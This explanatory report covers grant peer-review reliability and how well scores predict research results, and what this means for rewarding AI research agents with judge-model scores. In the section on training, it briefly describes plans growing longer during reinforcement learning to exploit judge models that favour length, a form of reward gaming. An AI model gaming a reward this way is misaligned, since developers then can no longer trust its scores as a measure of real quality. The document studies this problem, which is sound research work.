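# How well plans can be judged before they are carried out, and what this means for rewarding AI agents

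## What does it mean to judge a plan before it is carried out?

Judging a plan in advance means giving it a score, a rank or a yes-or-no decision before its results exist. Grant panels do this with research proposals, investors do it with young companies, and AI developers now do it with the plans that AI agents write. An agent here is a language model that works through a long task by itself, for instance by writing code, running it and reading the output. The evaluator is the person, panel or AI model that does the judging, and an AI model in this role is called a judge model.

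Suppose an AI research agent proposes 100 machine-learning experiments, but its owners have enough computing time to run only ten. This limit is realistic. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drew on 2,653 experiments that together used 171,862 hours on H100 graphics processors (GPUs), or about 65 hours each. At that average, all 100 experiments would take about 6,500 GPU-hours, and ten would take 650. To choose the ten, the owners need a way to score the proposals using only their text, perhaps their code, and the results of earlier experiments.

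Working systems already choose which plans to carry out. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, built an agent that writes 15 candidate programs at each step and runs only the one that a judge model selects. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems choose experiments. It gives the agent 40 GPU-hours, and using them well is meant to be the main difficulty. Good ideas can also be rare. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, cite another automated system, DeepScientist, which generated about 5,000 ideas, of which 21 led to genuine innovations.

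Funders have lived with the same problem for much longer. The European Research Council, or ERC, received 4,807 proposals for its 2026 Starting Grants, which go to early-career researchers, and could fund 8.8% of them. For the next call it expects to make 373 awards from 7,710 applications, according to Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026). The US National Institutes of Health had more than 35,000 applications under review for a single round, as NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports. Three assigned reviewers write critiques of each one, but most committees will discuss only 30–35% of them. Venture investors, too, turn away most of the companies that approach them. Between them these institutions have left decades of scores and decisions and, for the plans they backed, results. (One trap in this literature is the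 phrase "success rate". Berg (2026), in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates*, uses it in the usual way, for the probability that a proposal wins funding. It has nothing to do with whether the research then worked.)

Some funders have started to use judge models. In one British call for cybersecurity research, AI rejected half the applications before any person read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After a backlash, CRANE, the organisation behind the call, said it would reassess all the rejected applications, according to the same publication's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

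### When a score becomes a reward

In the cases so far, the agent uses the score only to choose a plan. It carries out the winning plan and drops the others, but the agent itself doesn't change. Scores can also be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number (the reward), and an update to the model's parameters makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

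*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) scores research plans before they are carried out. A language model extracts a research goal from a published paper, along with ten criteria that a good plan for that goal should meet. The model in training writes plans for the goal, and a frozen copy of the same model, which can see the criteria, acts as the judge model. The rubric reward is the share of criteria that the judge model finds satisfied, minus a penalty if the plan is too long.

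Say four plans for one goal, none of which has been carried out, satisfy 5, 6, 6 and 9 of the ten criteria, giving scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. The training method compares each score with the group's average of 0.65 and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation of 0.15. The best plan therefore gets about +1.7 and the weakest gets −1. Because only the differences within the group count, a judge model that scores the wrong plan higher pushes the training in the wrong direction as strongly as a correct judgment would have pushed it in the right one.

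This is a plan-level reward, a training or selection score that an agent's proposal receives before anything is carried out. Rewards for steps and for results come later. If the task is to improve an image classifier, a step reward might credit the agent for checking the data for duplicates before training, while a result reward would be the classifier's accuracy on images it has never seen. Scoring by results is called outcome-based evaluation, and scoring the plan or the steps without looking at the final result is called process-based evaluation. Both have defenders, but a plan-level reward has a practical advantage where running the plan is slow, expensive or, as in much of medicine, dangerous. Goel and colleagues accept that their scores are imperfect and argue that this is tolerable "so long as they are directionally correct". Whether they are is an empirical question, and answering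 it requires some terms from the study of measurement.

### Measuring accuracy and agreement

Suppose an evaluator ranks five plans, from best to worst, as A, B, C, D, E. All five are carried out, and the order by results is B, A, C, E, D. A correlation measures how closely two such lists match, from −1 (exact reversal) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect match). The rank correlation, which uses only the order, is 0.8 here. When one list holds scores given before execution and the other holds results, the correlation is called the evaluator's predictive validity.

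Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs from the same lists that the evaluator puts in the right order. Five plans make ten pairs, and the evaluator orders eight correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 80%. The correlation is also 0.8, but this is a coincidence, because the two measures use different scales. An evaluator that guesses at random scores, on average, 0 on correlation and 50% on pairwise accuracy.

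In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to predict how 269 changes to machine-learning programs would affect their scores. The predictions of the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a correlation of 0.7 with the measured changes (an R² of 0.49). Under a simple bell-curve model, running Claude's top-ranked idea would capture on average about 70% of the gain available from the best idea in the pool. Claude also predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time. That share rose when the researchers left out changes too small to matter, so an accuracy figure means little unless we know how hard the comparisons were. Foster and colleagues also discarded near-ties before measuring pairwise accuracy.

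Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different evaluators give the same plan the same score. It is usually expressed as a coefficient with a maximum of 1, and it can be calculated without knowing how the plans turned out. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, examined 2,267 recent British grant applications and found an average correlation of 0.24 between reviewers and 0.38 between members of the funding panels. If reviewers are interchangeable, roughly 24% of the variation in one reviewer's scores reflects something other reviewers also see. The rest is particular to that reviewer, and while some of it may be insight, some is surely taste or hasty reading.

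Low agreement between reviewers limits how valid a single score can be. If one reviewer gives a plan 9 and another gives it 3, at least one score is far off, whatever the plan goes on to achieve. For a typical evaluator from a large pool, the correlation between scores and results cannot exceed the square root of the reliability, which is about 0.49 for Yusuf's reviewers and 0.62 for the panellists. Actual validity may be far lower. An unusually perceptive reviewer could exceed these limits, but a funder cannot know in advance who that is. Averaging several reviewers' scores raises the limit, because errors peculiar to one person partly cancel.

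Errors that all evaluators share do not cancel out, so evaluators can agree and all be wrong. Five reviewers who each prefer whichever plan has the most confident prose will have a perfect reliability of 1, but their validity will be 0 if confident prose has no bearing on results.

Judge models seem to show a milder effect of this kind. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had AI agents propose sets of five small experiments and asked other models to rank the experiments within each set. The judge models gave the top rank to the experiment the agent had written down first in 39% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance. Foster and colleagues combined three judge models by majority vote. Individually, the models had pairwise accuracies between 65% and 67%, and the vote reached 68%. If their errors had been independent, the vote should have reached about 73%, so the models probably get many of the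 same pairs wrong.

The distinction also matters when interpreting benchmarks. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected experienced AI safety researchers' preferences between research proposals. Estimated agreement between the researchers was 53% at first, barely above chance. It reached 77% on a final set of pairs, for which the researchers had discussed their disagreements and Baig and colleagues had kept only confident judgements with wide score gaps. Because the labels record preferences rather than results, a judge model that matched all of them would share these researchers' taste but might still be wrong about which proposals would produce better results.

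Scores can be compared with results only for plans that are carried out, and choosing those plans by score can make the scores look less predictive than they are. Suppose the scores of the 100 proposed experiments have a correlation of 0.5 with how well each experiment would turn out. If only the ten with the highest scores are run, the correlation among those ten will on average be only about 0.23, assuming bell-shaped distributions. The correlation falls because the ten plans have similar scores, not because the evaluator has become worse. This effect is called range restriction, and it affects almost any study that uses only funded projects. Kanke avoided it by having a separate AI system attempt all 415 proposed experiments, including those that the agents ranked last.

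### Sound, faithful, successful

A high score for a plan might mean that the plan is sound, that the proposer will carry it out as written, or that it will succeed. People easily confuse these meanings, and they can't tell from a single number which one the evaluator intended.

Soundness is the easiest of these to see in a written plan. A plan is sound if, properly executed, it would test what it sets out to test or offer a reasonable route to its goal, and a careful reader can often spot a flaw such as a missing control group. Success also depends on the world and on the threshold the proposer chooses. In Kanke's study, each agent stated in advance a numerical threshold that its result should pass. Among experiments that model auditors afterwards judged valid and faithful to the plan, 25% of those from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol passed, against 52% of those from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude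 Opus 5.5. The two GPT models usually required the edge of a confidence interval to clear the threshold, a stricter test than the others tended to set, so the gap doesn't show that the Claude models had better ideas. In one case, four proposals tested the same hypothesis and all four results supported it. Three had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed.

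Reviewers can see least about whether the proposer will follow the plan. Bansal and colleagues had two different models implement the same 66 ideas, and 58 of them gave nearly the same result with both models. Those were mostly precise, single changes to a program. Open-ended projects drift from their plans much more. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, watched agents begin with their most ambitious hypothesis, reject it after experiments too small to be conclusive, and end up with their weakest approach. A reviewer who scored the opening plan would not have been judging the project the agents actually carried out.

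The three uncertainties also compound. If a plan has an 80% chance of being sound, a 70% chance of being carried out faithfully if it is sound, and a 50% chance of working if both hold, the chance of all three is 28%. An evaluator could therefore be right about the plan's chance of being sound and still tell the funder very little about the chance that all three hold.

### Where human funding is a weak guide to AI training

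The best long-run evidence on judging plans in advance comes from the archives of grant review and investment, but these settings differ from AI training in at least three ways.

Grant applicants and AI agents differ in how many plans they can put forward. Under the 2027 rules, an ERC applicant may normally submit only one proposal, and a low mark in a recent call can bar the applicant altogether, according to *The ERC has published the 2027 work programme*. An agent can draft thousands of plans. Choosing the top scorer from a larger pool yields a better plan on average, but the score overstates the plan's quality by more, because the choice also selects more strongly for the evaluator's mistakes. With a validity of 0.5 and normally distributed scores, the top scorer of ten plans is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in score and 0.8 in quality. For the top scorer of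 100 plans, the figures are about 2.5 and 1.25.

Feedback is usually faster for AI, though how much faster varies. The 2026 Starting Grant call closed on 14 October 2025, according to ERC's *Starting Grants 2026 applications* (2025). The winners learned of their awards in September 2026, and their projects can run for five years, as UKRO's *The ERC announces the winners of its 2026 Starting Grant competition* notes, so some results will not arrive before 2031. The median experiment in Kanke's study took 12 minutes to implement, but Kanke had capped the experiments at 45 minutes on one GPU. When Wang and colleagues trained a coding model by reinforcement learning, their experiments averaged about 400 GPU-hours each. The more compute an experiment needs, the more tempting it is to rely on a score for the plan, and the fewer results there will be to check that score against.

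The most important difference is probably how much the proposer learns from the score. Grant applicants do adapt to reviewers, and the ERC's president, Maria Leptin, told reporters that language models now help them write proposals much faster, Daily Baltic reports. But an applicant learns from a rejection only every year or two, while in reinforcement learning every batch of scores changes the proposer. In early experiments by Goel and colleagues, plans grew much longer during training. A longer plan is more likely to touch each criterion, and judge models tend to favour length anyway, so the researchers imposed a limit. Training past the point where a rising score still reflects rising quality is called over-optimisation. A validity figure from a grant archive describes how well an evaluator judges proposals that nobody had trained against that evaluator. A judge model that starts a training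 run with the same validity may lose it by the end.

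## Do reviewers of the same proposal agree with each other?

Reviewers don't agree much. Two experts' scores for the same grant proposals usually have a correlation between 0.15 and 0.35, and the correlation can drop close to zero when all the proposals are good.

### The simulated NIH panels

NIH doesn't let researchers watch its review meetings, so a group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison staged its own. For *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 experienced reviewers and divided them into four panels. The panels reviewed real cancer-research applications from a shared pool of 25. NIH had funded 16 of these at the first attempt and the other nine only after revision, and the panels saw the original versions of those nine. Three reviewers in a panel scored each application in advance, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst), and the panel then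 met to discuss the better-scoring half, as NIH panels do.

Pier and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient that is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly, 0 when they agree no more than chance, and negative when they agree less than chance. By convention, 0.67 is the minimum for tentative conclusions. Before discussion, alpha across individual reviewers was 0.084.

In 2018 the group published a closer analysis of the same 25 applications, using the initial ratings and written critiques of 43 reviewers. The estimated reliability was zero, with a 95% confidence interval reaching up to 0.14. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), the university's account of the work, quotes Pier on how the reviewers disagreed. Each reviewer was consistent in their own scoring, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same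 number of weaknesses. One might list four weaknesses and give a 2, while another might list four and give a 5. The reviewers also disagreed about what the strengths and weaknesses were.

Rescaling each reviewer's scores to correct for harshness or leniency would make reviewers agree only slightly more. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders and calculated that removing every reviewer's habitual harshness or leniency would reduce disagreement by about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement comes from how individual reviewers respond to particular applications, which rescaling can't correct.

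### What a panel's consensus is worth

Discussion appeared to fix the low agreement within panels. Average alpha rose from 0.09 before the meeting to 0.55 afterwards among the three assigned reviewers, and to 0.67 when the other panellists' scores were included. Part of the rise from 0.55 to 0.67 comes from the rules, because the assigned reviewers announce their final scores and the other panellists are expected to score within that range or declare that they are departing from it.

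Pier and colleagues also compared panels that had discussed the same applications and found that the panels had not converged on the same scores. Alpha between panels was 0.23 before discussion and −0.05 after it. On a scale from 10 (best) to 90 (worst), one application, given the pseudonym Abel, scored 20 in one panel, 29 in another and 50 in a third, while a fourth panel did not discuss it.

The transcripts show how this can happen. In one panel, all three reviewers of the "Molloy" application announced a final score of 4. The chair said the discussion had raised serious concerns and that 4 was "a very high score", and all three moved to 5. Reviewers in another panel had started from the same average as these three, 3.0, and stayed there. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report a correlation of 0.94 between the time a panel spent discussing scores in this way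 and how far its reviewers' scores converged. With four panels, the correlation is only suggestive, but it fits the transcripts, in which each panel was working out for itself what a 4 meant.

The evidence that discussion pushes panels apart is weaker than the evidence that it fails to bring them together. For the 12 applications that more than one panel discussed, the typical gap between the highest and lowest panel averages grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points after discussion, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). Pier and colleagues also cite a Finnish experiment in which two panels reviewed the same 65 applications and discussion did not make the scores more reliable.

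Even when the members of one panel agree closely, a funder therefore learns little about what another panel would have decided. The same limit applies to labels for judge models, such as those in the TASTE benchmark, where the researchers had discussed their disagreements. A second group would have to work separately to show how much of the final agreement was particular to the first.

### Were the proposals too similar?

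The main objection to the zero is that all 25 applications were good enough to win funding eventually. Reliability is a ratio. It divides the variance between proposals by the total variance, which also includes the disagreement among reviewers of the same proposal:

reliability = variance between proposals ÷ (variance between proposals + variance within proposals)

Removing the weak proposals shrinks the numerator, but reviewers disagree as much as before, so the coefficient falls. This is range restriction again, here affecting measured agreement rather than the link between scores and results.

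Measured reliability can fall sharply when only the best-scoring applications are compared. In one programme reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences, which organises peer review for funders, the reliability of a single reviewer was 0.37 across all 72 applications. Among the 55 best-scoring applications, it was about 0.04, because the variance between proposals was only 0.015, against 0.386 within them. NIH's scores follow the same pattern. In a random sample of 2,076 applications from 2014–2016, covering the full range of quality, reliability was 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. If we keep only the best-scoring two-thirds, the estimate is zero. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* notes that several of the lowest published figures come from studies with a restricted range of applications.

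The objection is right, but these numbers exaggerate it. They come from sorting applications by the same scores whose agreement is then measured. Sorting in this way pushes the applications' average scores together and leaves the quarrels over each application intact. In the Wisconsin study other reviewers, at NIH, had done the sorting. Suppose a single reviewer's reliability is 0.34 and an earlier group of three reviewers picked out the top 18% of applications, roughly the band from which the 25 came. Under a bell-curve model, new reviewers of those applications should still show a reliability of about 0.2, which is above the study's upper limit of 0.14. So the narrow range probably explains much of the zero, but perhaps not all of it. (The statistics add some doubt of their own. With only a few ratings per application, the standard method can return exactly zero when the true value is small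 but positive.)

A larger experiment from the same university, reported in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019), avoided the shortage of ratings by having 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviews per proposal. Half of the proposals were original versions that NIH had turned down, some with middling scores. The average of three reviewers' ratings had a reliability of 0.2, which implies about 0.08 for one reviewer. That is above zero but well below 0.34, though all 48 proposals had eventually won funding.

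Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed most on the quality of the investigator, while agreement on the significance of the research was among the lowest. They suggest that reviewers may judge investigators by counting publications and past grants. Reviewers can easily agree on such counts, whether or not the counts are relevant to the project.

### Larger samples

In a classic experiment reported in 1981, Cole, Cole and Simon sent 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had already reviewed to a second set of reviewers. About a quarter of the funding decisions would have changed. If half the proposals are funded, a lottery would change half the decisions, so the reviewers did considerably better than chance. In 2008, Marsh, Jayasinghe and Bond examined 10,023 ratings for the Australian Research Council. Hesselberg and colleagues report that Marsh's team called low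 agreement the "most basic, broadly supported, and damning criticism" of grant review.

Estimates from larger or less selected samples are fairly similar. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) used 23,414 ratings of proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. Yusuf's British reviewers had a correlation of 0.24, and Yusuf also cites a figure of 0.2 for 4,000 social science proposals. The table lists the main estimates and the range of proposals each is based on.

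| Proposals | Range of quality | Reliability of one reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to NIH, 2018 analysis | All eventually funded | 0 |
| 48 to NIH, Forscher and colleagues | All eventually funded, half after an initial rejection | About 0.08 |
| 2,331 to the Australian Research Council | Top 78% | 0.15 |
| 24,690 to four Norwegian funders, Hesselberg and colleagues | All with at least two comparable reviews | 0.18–0.29 |
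| 8,329 to the Austrian Science Fund, Mutz and colleagues | Full | 0.26 |
| 150 to the US National Science Foundation | Full | 0.17–0.37 |
| 2,076 to NIH | Full | 0.34 |
| 72 reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences | Full | 0.37 |

A funder with an ordinary mix of applications can reasonably expect agreement of 0.2 to 0.35. For a funder choosing among applications that have already survived a first cut, the figures near the top of the table are probably a better guide, because it has to choose within a narrow range of quality. Zero agreement on good proposals suggests that the final choice among them may be close to arbitrary, though defenders of peer review are right that this doesn't make the whole process arbitrary.

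Some funders report much better agreement, but this may reflect how similar the proposals' scores are. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* describes "overall high agreement" between the experts who score proposals for European Union research fellowships and training networks, and suggests that the proposals' high quality may be part of the reason. If nearly every proposal gets a high mark, reviewers' marks will be close together even when they can't tell one proposal from another. Of the four funders Hesselberg and colleagues studied, the Foundation Dam had the smallest typical gap between a reviewer's score and the application's average, 0.54 points on a seven-point scale. It also had the lowest reliability, 0.18, because its applications all received similar scores.

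Reviewers seem to agree most about which proposals to reject. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* drew a hypothetical funding line at 2.0 on a scale where 1 is the best score and 5 the worst. Pairs of reviewers agreed on which side of the line a proposal fell for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. This contrast is partly due to where the line is. The fundable range is narrow, so a small difference of opinion can put two reviewers on opposite sides of the line. Two reviewers can disagree about how bad a weak proposal is and still both reject it, though, and that shared decision is what matters to a funder.

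### Should experts disagree?

The blog post *peer review agreement* argues that disagreement between reviewers, which this section has so far treated as error, can be a strength, because a funder would have little reason to invite several reviewers if it expected them all to say the same thing. The post draws on the philosopher Carole Lee, who explains why reviewers might reasonably disagree. They may come from different subfields and be able to assess different parts of a proposal. They may also share a value such as originality but differ over what counts as original. For example, a statistician who marks a trial down for its sample size and a clinician who marks it up for its importance could both be correct.

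There is some evidence that reviewers mostly notice different things. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) broke expert reviews of two proposals into individual claims and found no direct contradictions among the four reviewers of either one, though two proposals is a very small sample. Hesselberg and colleagues predicted that hand-picked specialists would agree more than general panel members, but found about 15% more disagreement among the specialists. They suggest that specialists may be more aware of the issues on which informed people differ.

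But that 15% is less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Differences in reviewers' age and gender mattered even less. If most disagreement came from a sensible division of labour, reviewers' roles and backgrounds should predict more of it.

A funder gains from asking both the statistician and the clinician if it reads and weighs their comments. The more serious difficulty arises when it asks only one of them and records a number, because the number then depends on which one it asked. Hesselberg and colleagues compare this to a thermometer whose readings, taken moments apart, differ by 3 °C. Nobody could rely on that thermometer, however good the reason for the variation. A plan-level reward is also a single number, and the defence of disagreement is weaker for scores than for written reviews.

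### Does seeing the results help?

Perhaps reviewers disagree about proposals because they have to imagine work that doesn't exist yet. Reviews of finished papers provide a rough test of this. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent a sample of submitted papers to two separate committees. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021. The conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so a committee choosing at random would have rejected about three-quarters of them. Under a bell-curve model, these figures correspond to a correlation of about 0.55 between the two committees' judgements. By comparison, the average of three NIH reviewers' scores for proposed research had a reliability of 0.61.

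Reviewers also agreed little in other studies of finished work. The Scientist's *Useless Peer Review?* describes an analysis by Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki of expert scores for published papers in two databases, one with 5,811 papers and the other with 716. Reviewers gave a paper the same score about half the time, only slightly more often than expected by chance. The blog post *reproducible peer review* describes a study by Rothwell and Martyn of submissions to two neuroscience journals. At one journal, with 179 pairs of reviews, the two reviewers would have agreed on about 53% of papers by chance, and the actual rate was little higher.

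These comparisons are imperfect because published papers have already passed one review, so range restriction affects them too, and because conference committees work differently from grant panels. A proper test would have the same people score a set of plans and later score the results. Still, if uncertainty about the results were the main cause of disagreement, reviewers should agree much more once the results are in, and there is no sign that they do. One possible reason is that reviewers of a finished paper still have to decide how much it matters.

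People agree more closely on a measured result than on the quality of a proposal. Two people who run the same image classifier on the same test images will get the same accuracy, or very nearly. They agree because the measurement was fixed in advance, so evaluators who read the results and then give an overall impression may not agree any more than reviewers of the proposal do.

### AI reviewers

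Researchers usually test AI reviewers of proposals by comparing their scores with human ones. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) gave 70 research proposals to four judge models, one each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba. None of the four is among the strongest models now available. Each model scored every proposal on six criteria and then ranked the proposals that addressed the same research question. The researchers measured how closely each model agreed with the combined judgement of a human panel, and compared this with how closely individual human reviewers agreed with it.

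This is a sensible design, but the comparison is easy to misread. With Yusuf's correlation of 0.24 between reviewers, a model that captured everything the reviewers had in common, and nothing else, would have a correlation of about 0.49 with any one of them. That is twice the correlation between reviewers, even though the model would add nothing to what they collectively knew. The comparison can also be unfair to the model if each human reviewer is compared with a three-person average that includes their own score. That correlation is about 0.70, whereas a reviewer's correlation with the average of the other two is about 0.30.

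Reviewers can also agree because they share a bias. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) tests models on applications to the Swedish Medical Research Council, and compares how well the models agree with the experts to how well the experts agree with each other. The applications come from a dataset that Wennerås and Wold used in 1997 to show that the council's reviewers had given women lower scores than equally productive men. A model that closely reproduced those scores would have reproduced the bias too.

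Agreement between judge models is even weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between people is. If one model scores a plan twice with its random sampling switched off, it will give nearly the same score both times. That makes the model very reliable in the sense used here, but it is no evidence that the score is right. Agreement between different models is better evidence, though still limited if they share as many errors as the three in Foster and colleagues' majority vote seem to.

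La Caixa, a Spanish foundation, uses language models to help screen out weak proposals, according to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* The models score incoming proposals, and two human experts take a quick look at the lowest-scoring ones. La Caixa rejects a proposal without a full review only if both experts also judge it weak. This is a reasonable place to start, because human reviewers agree most about weak proposals. However, the safeguard depends on the experts judging independently, which may be harder if they know that a model scored the proposal low.

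## Do grant scores predict what funded research achieves?

Grants with better review scores lead, on average, to more papers, citations and patents, but the score is a poor guide to what any single grant will achieve. Two groups of researchers analysed largely the same NIH grants and got numbers that agree, but they drew different conclusions. One concluded that peer review picks out promising research, and the other that it does little better than chance at ranking good applications.

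### Two readings of one dataset

Li and Agha published the favourable analysis in 2015, and Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science* reprints it with notes. They examined 137,215 R01 grants, NIH's main type of research grant, awarded from 1980 to 2008. An application's score was its percentile rank among those its committee had reviewed that year, with lower scores being better. For each grant, Li and Agha counted the papers that acknowledged it within five years, the citations those papers had received by 2013, and the patents that acknowledged the grant or cited its papers. They left out rejected applications because money itself helps people publish, so comparing funded with unfunded researchers may only show that grants are useful.

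Scores could also predict citations without any insight from reviewers, because a panel might favour famous applicants, whose papers attract citations anyway. Li and Agha therefore added controls in stages. The table shows the expected drop in results when a grant's score is one standard deviation (about ten percentile points) worse.

| What the comparison holds constant | Publications | Citations |
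|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −14.6% | −18.6% |
| Review committee, year and NIH institute | −8.8% | −19.6% |
| Also the applicant's publication record | −7.4% | −15.2% |
| Also degrees, experience, past grants, institution, gender and ethnicity | −7.3% | −14.8% |

About three-quarters of the citation effect within committees survives all the controls, so the reviewers apparently knew something that wasn't in the measured parts of a CV. They did best with exceptional work. A score one standard deviation worse went with 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%, and with 14% fewer patents. But Li and Agha found no sign that reviewers could screen out grants whose papers hardly anyone would cite. (The weakest proposals, on which reviewers agree most, never got funded and so aren't in the data.)

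Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, analyzed the 102,740 grants in this dataset that scored at the 20th percentile or better. NIH now rarely funds applications with worse scores, so they wanted to know whether reviewers can rank the applications above that line. The correlation between percentile and productivity was about 0.09 (r² = 0.0078). They also split the grants at the median number of citations. If we draw one grant at random from each half, the more-cited grant has the better score 54% of the time (an area under the ROC curve, or AUC, of 0.54), compared with 50% for guessing. Among the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

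Fang and colleagues also calculated that if NIH funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, a grant in the more-cited half would have a 58% chance of being funded. That looks too high, since the AUC and the correlation both imply about 53%. The difference may arise because whole-number scores don't divide neatly into halves.

The two analyses seem to conflict mainly because they measure the effect against different things. Li and Agha compare it with the average grant, which received 291 citations, so a drop of 18.6% is about 54 citations. Fang and colleagues compare it with the much larger spread between grants. The standard deviation in the full dataset was 574 citations, and dividing 54 by 574 gives a correlation of about 0.09, the same as Fang and colleagues found in their subset. An average gain of 54 citations per grant is valuable to a funder that backs thousands of projects,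 but someone judging a single proposal learns very little from its score.

In *What does peer review know*, Clancy suspects that the choice of statistical model also matters. Li and Agha modelled percentage changes in citations, while Fang and colleagues modelled raw counts, which a few huge successes can dominate. Clancy prefers percentages for data this skewed, but thinks both analyses show that the scores are not very informative.

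Fang and colleagues found that grants at the 2nd percentile or better received significantly more citations than the rest. Among grants with worse scores, neighbouring percentiles did not differ significantly. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) describes this as "essentially no signal" between the 2nd and 20th percentiles, which goes further than the evidence. Each percentile point contains about 5,000 grants, and citations per grant have a standard deviation near 574, so the averages of two neighbouring points will typically differ by about 11 citations by chance. The overall trend was 9.6 citations per point, and comparing neighbouring points would usually miss a real difference of that size.

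Fang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the correlation could be spurious. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while NIH became more selective, so recent grants tend to have both better scores and more citations. Fang's team could not adjust for the year of award, but Li and Agha did. The citation effect remained, although the publication effect fell by almost half.

### More results per grant, or per dollar?

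Better-scored grants may also produce more because they get more money. *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (2015) followed 6,873 cardiovascular grants that NIH's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute awarded between 1980 and 2011. It counted "top-10%" papers, those with more citations than 90% of papers of the same type, topic and year. Grants with better percentiles produced somewhat more of these papers, but percentile predicted them barely better than chance (AUC 0.52). Those grants also had larger budgets, and the study found no relation between a grant's percentile and its number of top papers per million dollars spent.

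Earlier studies at the same institute had similar results. Danthi and colleagues found no link between percentile and citations among 1,492 grants. *Prior publication productivity, grant percentile ranking, and topic-normalized citation impact* (Kaltman, Evans and colleagues, 2014) then adjusted citations for scientific field and still found no association between percentile and citations per dollar.

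It isn't clear how to interpret the budgets. Reviewers may prefer ambitious projects, which cost more and achieve more, so dividing by cost would hide some of the reviewers' skill. Or NIH may give more money to the projects it favours, and the money then produces the papers. Li and Agha's main analysis did not control for grant size, so the effect they found could be partly due to the extra money. An AI developer would face the same problem if it gave its highest-rated experiments extra computing time and then used their results to validate the ratings.

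### Grants from further down the scale

NIH funds so few applications with poor scores that its records are poorly suited to measuring how well scores predict results across the full range. In *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014) studied a biomedical programme that funded applications with worse scores. The American Institute of Biological Sciences reviewed 2,063 applications to the programme, and the funder, which they could not name, funded 227. They report an R² of 0.44 between scores and citations, equivalent to a correlation of 0.66, which is far higher than any found at NIH.

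But the 0.66 describes averages of grants, and averaging removes much of the scatter that makes single grants hard to predict. Gallo and colleagues grouped grants that had the same score, averaged the citations in each of the 21 groups, and fitted a line to the averages. They also compared individual grants that scored 1.7 or better with those that scored 1.8 or worse, on a scale where 1 is best. The result (t = 2.66, p = 0.008) corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.2.

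A time trend may explain part of this, because both scores and citations improved over the programme's eight years. Budgets are a less likely explanation, since they were almost unrelated to scores or citations. Gallo and colleagues also excluded one outlier, an exceptionally cited grant with a good score, and this if anything weakened their result.

In 2009 NIH received $1.7 billion of economic stimulus money for many projects that it would normally have rejected. Park, Lee and Kim compared these projects with ordinary grants. Clancy reports that the ordinary grants produced 13% more publications and had a 7% chance of producing a paper in the most-cited 5% of the sample, compared with 4% for the stimulus grants. The ordinary grants included the very best applications, so the difference between applications just above and just below the cut-off is probably smaller.

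### Correcting for the missing applications

A standard formula estimates how much range restriction has weakened a correlation, such as one of 0.10 within the top fifth of scores, which is close to what Fang and colleagues found. The formula assumes that scores across all applicants follow a bell curve, and that results rise with scores along a straight line, with the same scatter at every score.

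On a bell curve, scores in the top fifth have a standard deviation only 0.47 times that of the full set. Extending the range to all applicants therefore increases the part of the results that scores explain, but leaves the scatter as it was. If results in the top fifth have a standard deviation of 1:

- explained part: 0.10 in the top fifth, and 0.10 ÷ 0.47 = 0.21 among all applicants
- unexplained part: √(1 − 0.10²) = 0.995 in both
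- correlation among all applicants: 0.21 ÷ √(0.21² + 0.995²) = 0.21

A correlation of 0.21 means a pairwise accuracy of about 57%. Disagreement between reviewers can't be the main reason the correlation is so low. The average score from three NIH reviewers has a reliability of 0.61 across the full range, which would allow a correlation of up to 0.78. Most of the shortfall must come from errors that reviewers share, events nobody could foresee, or the way researchers measure results.

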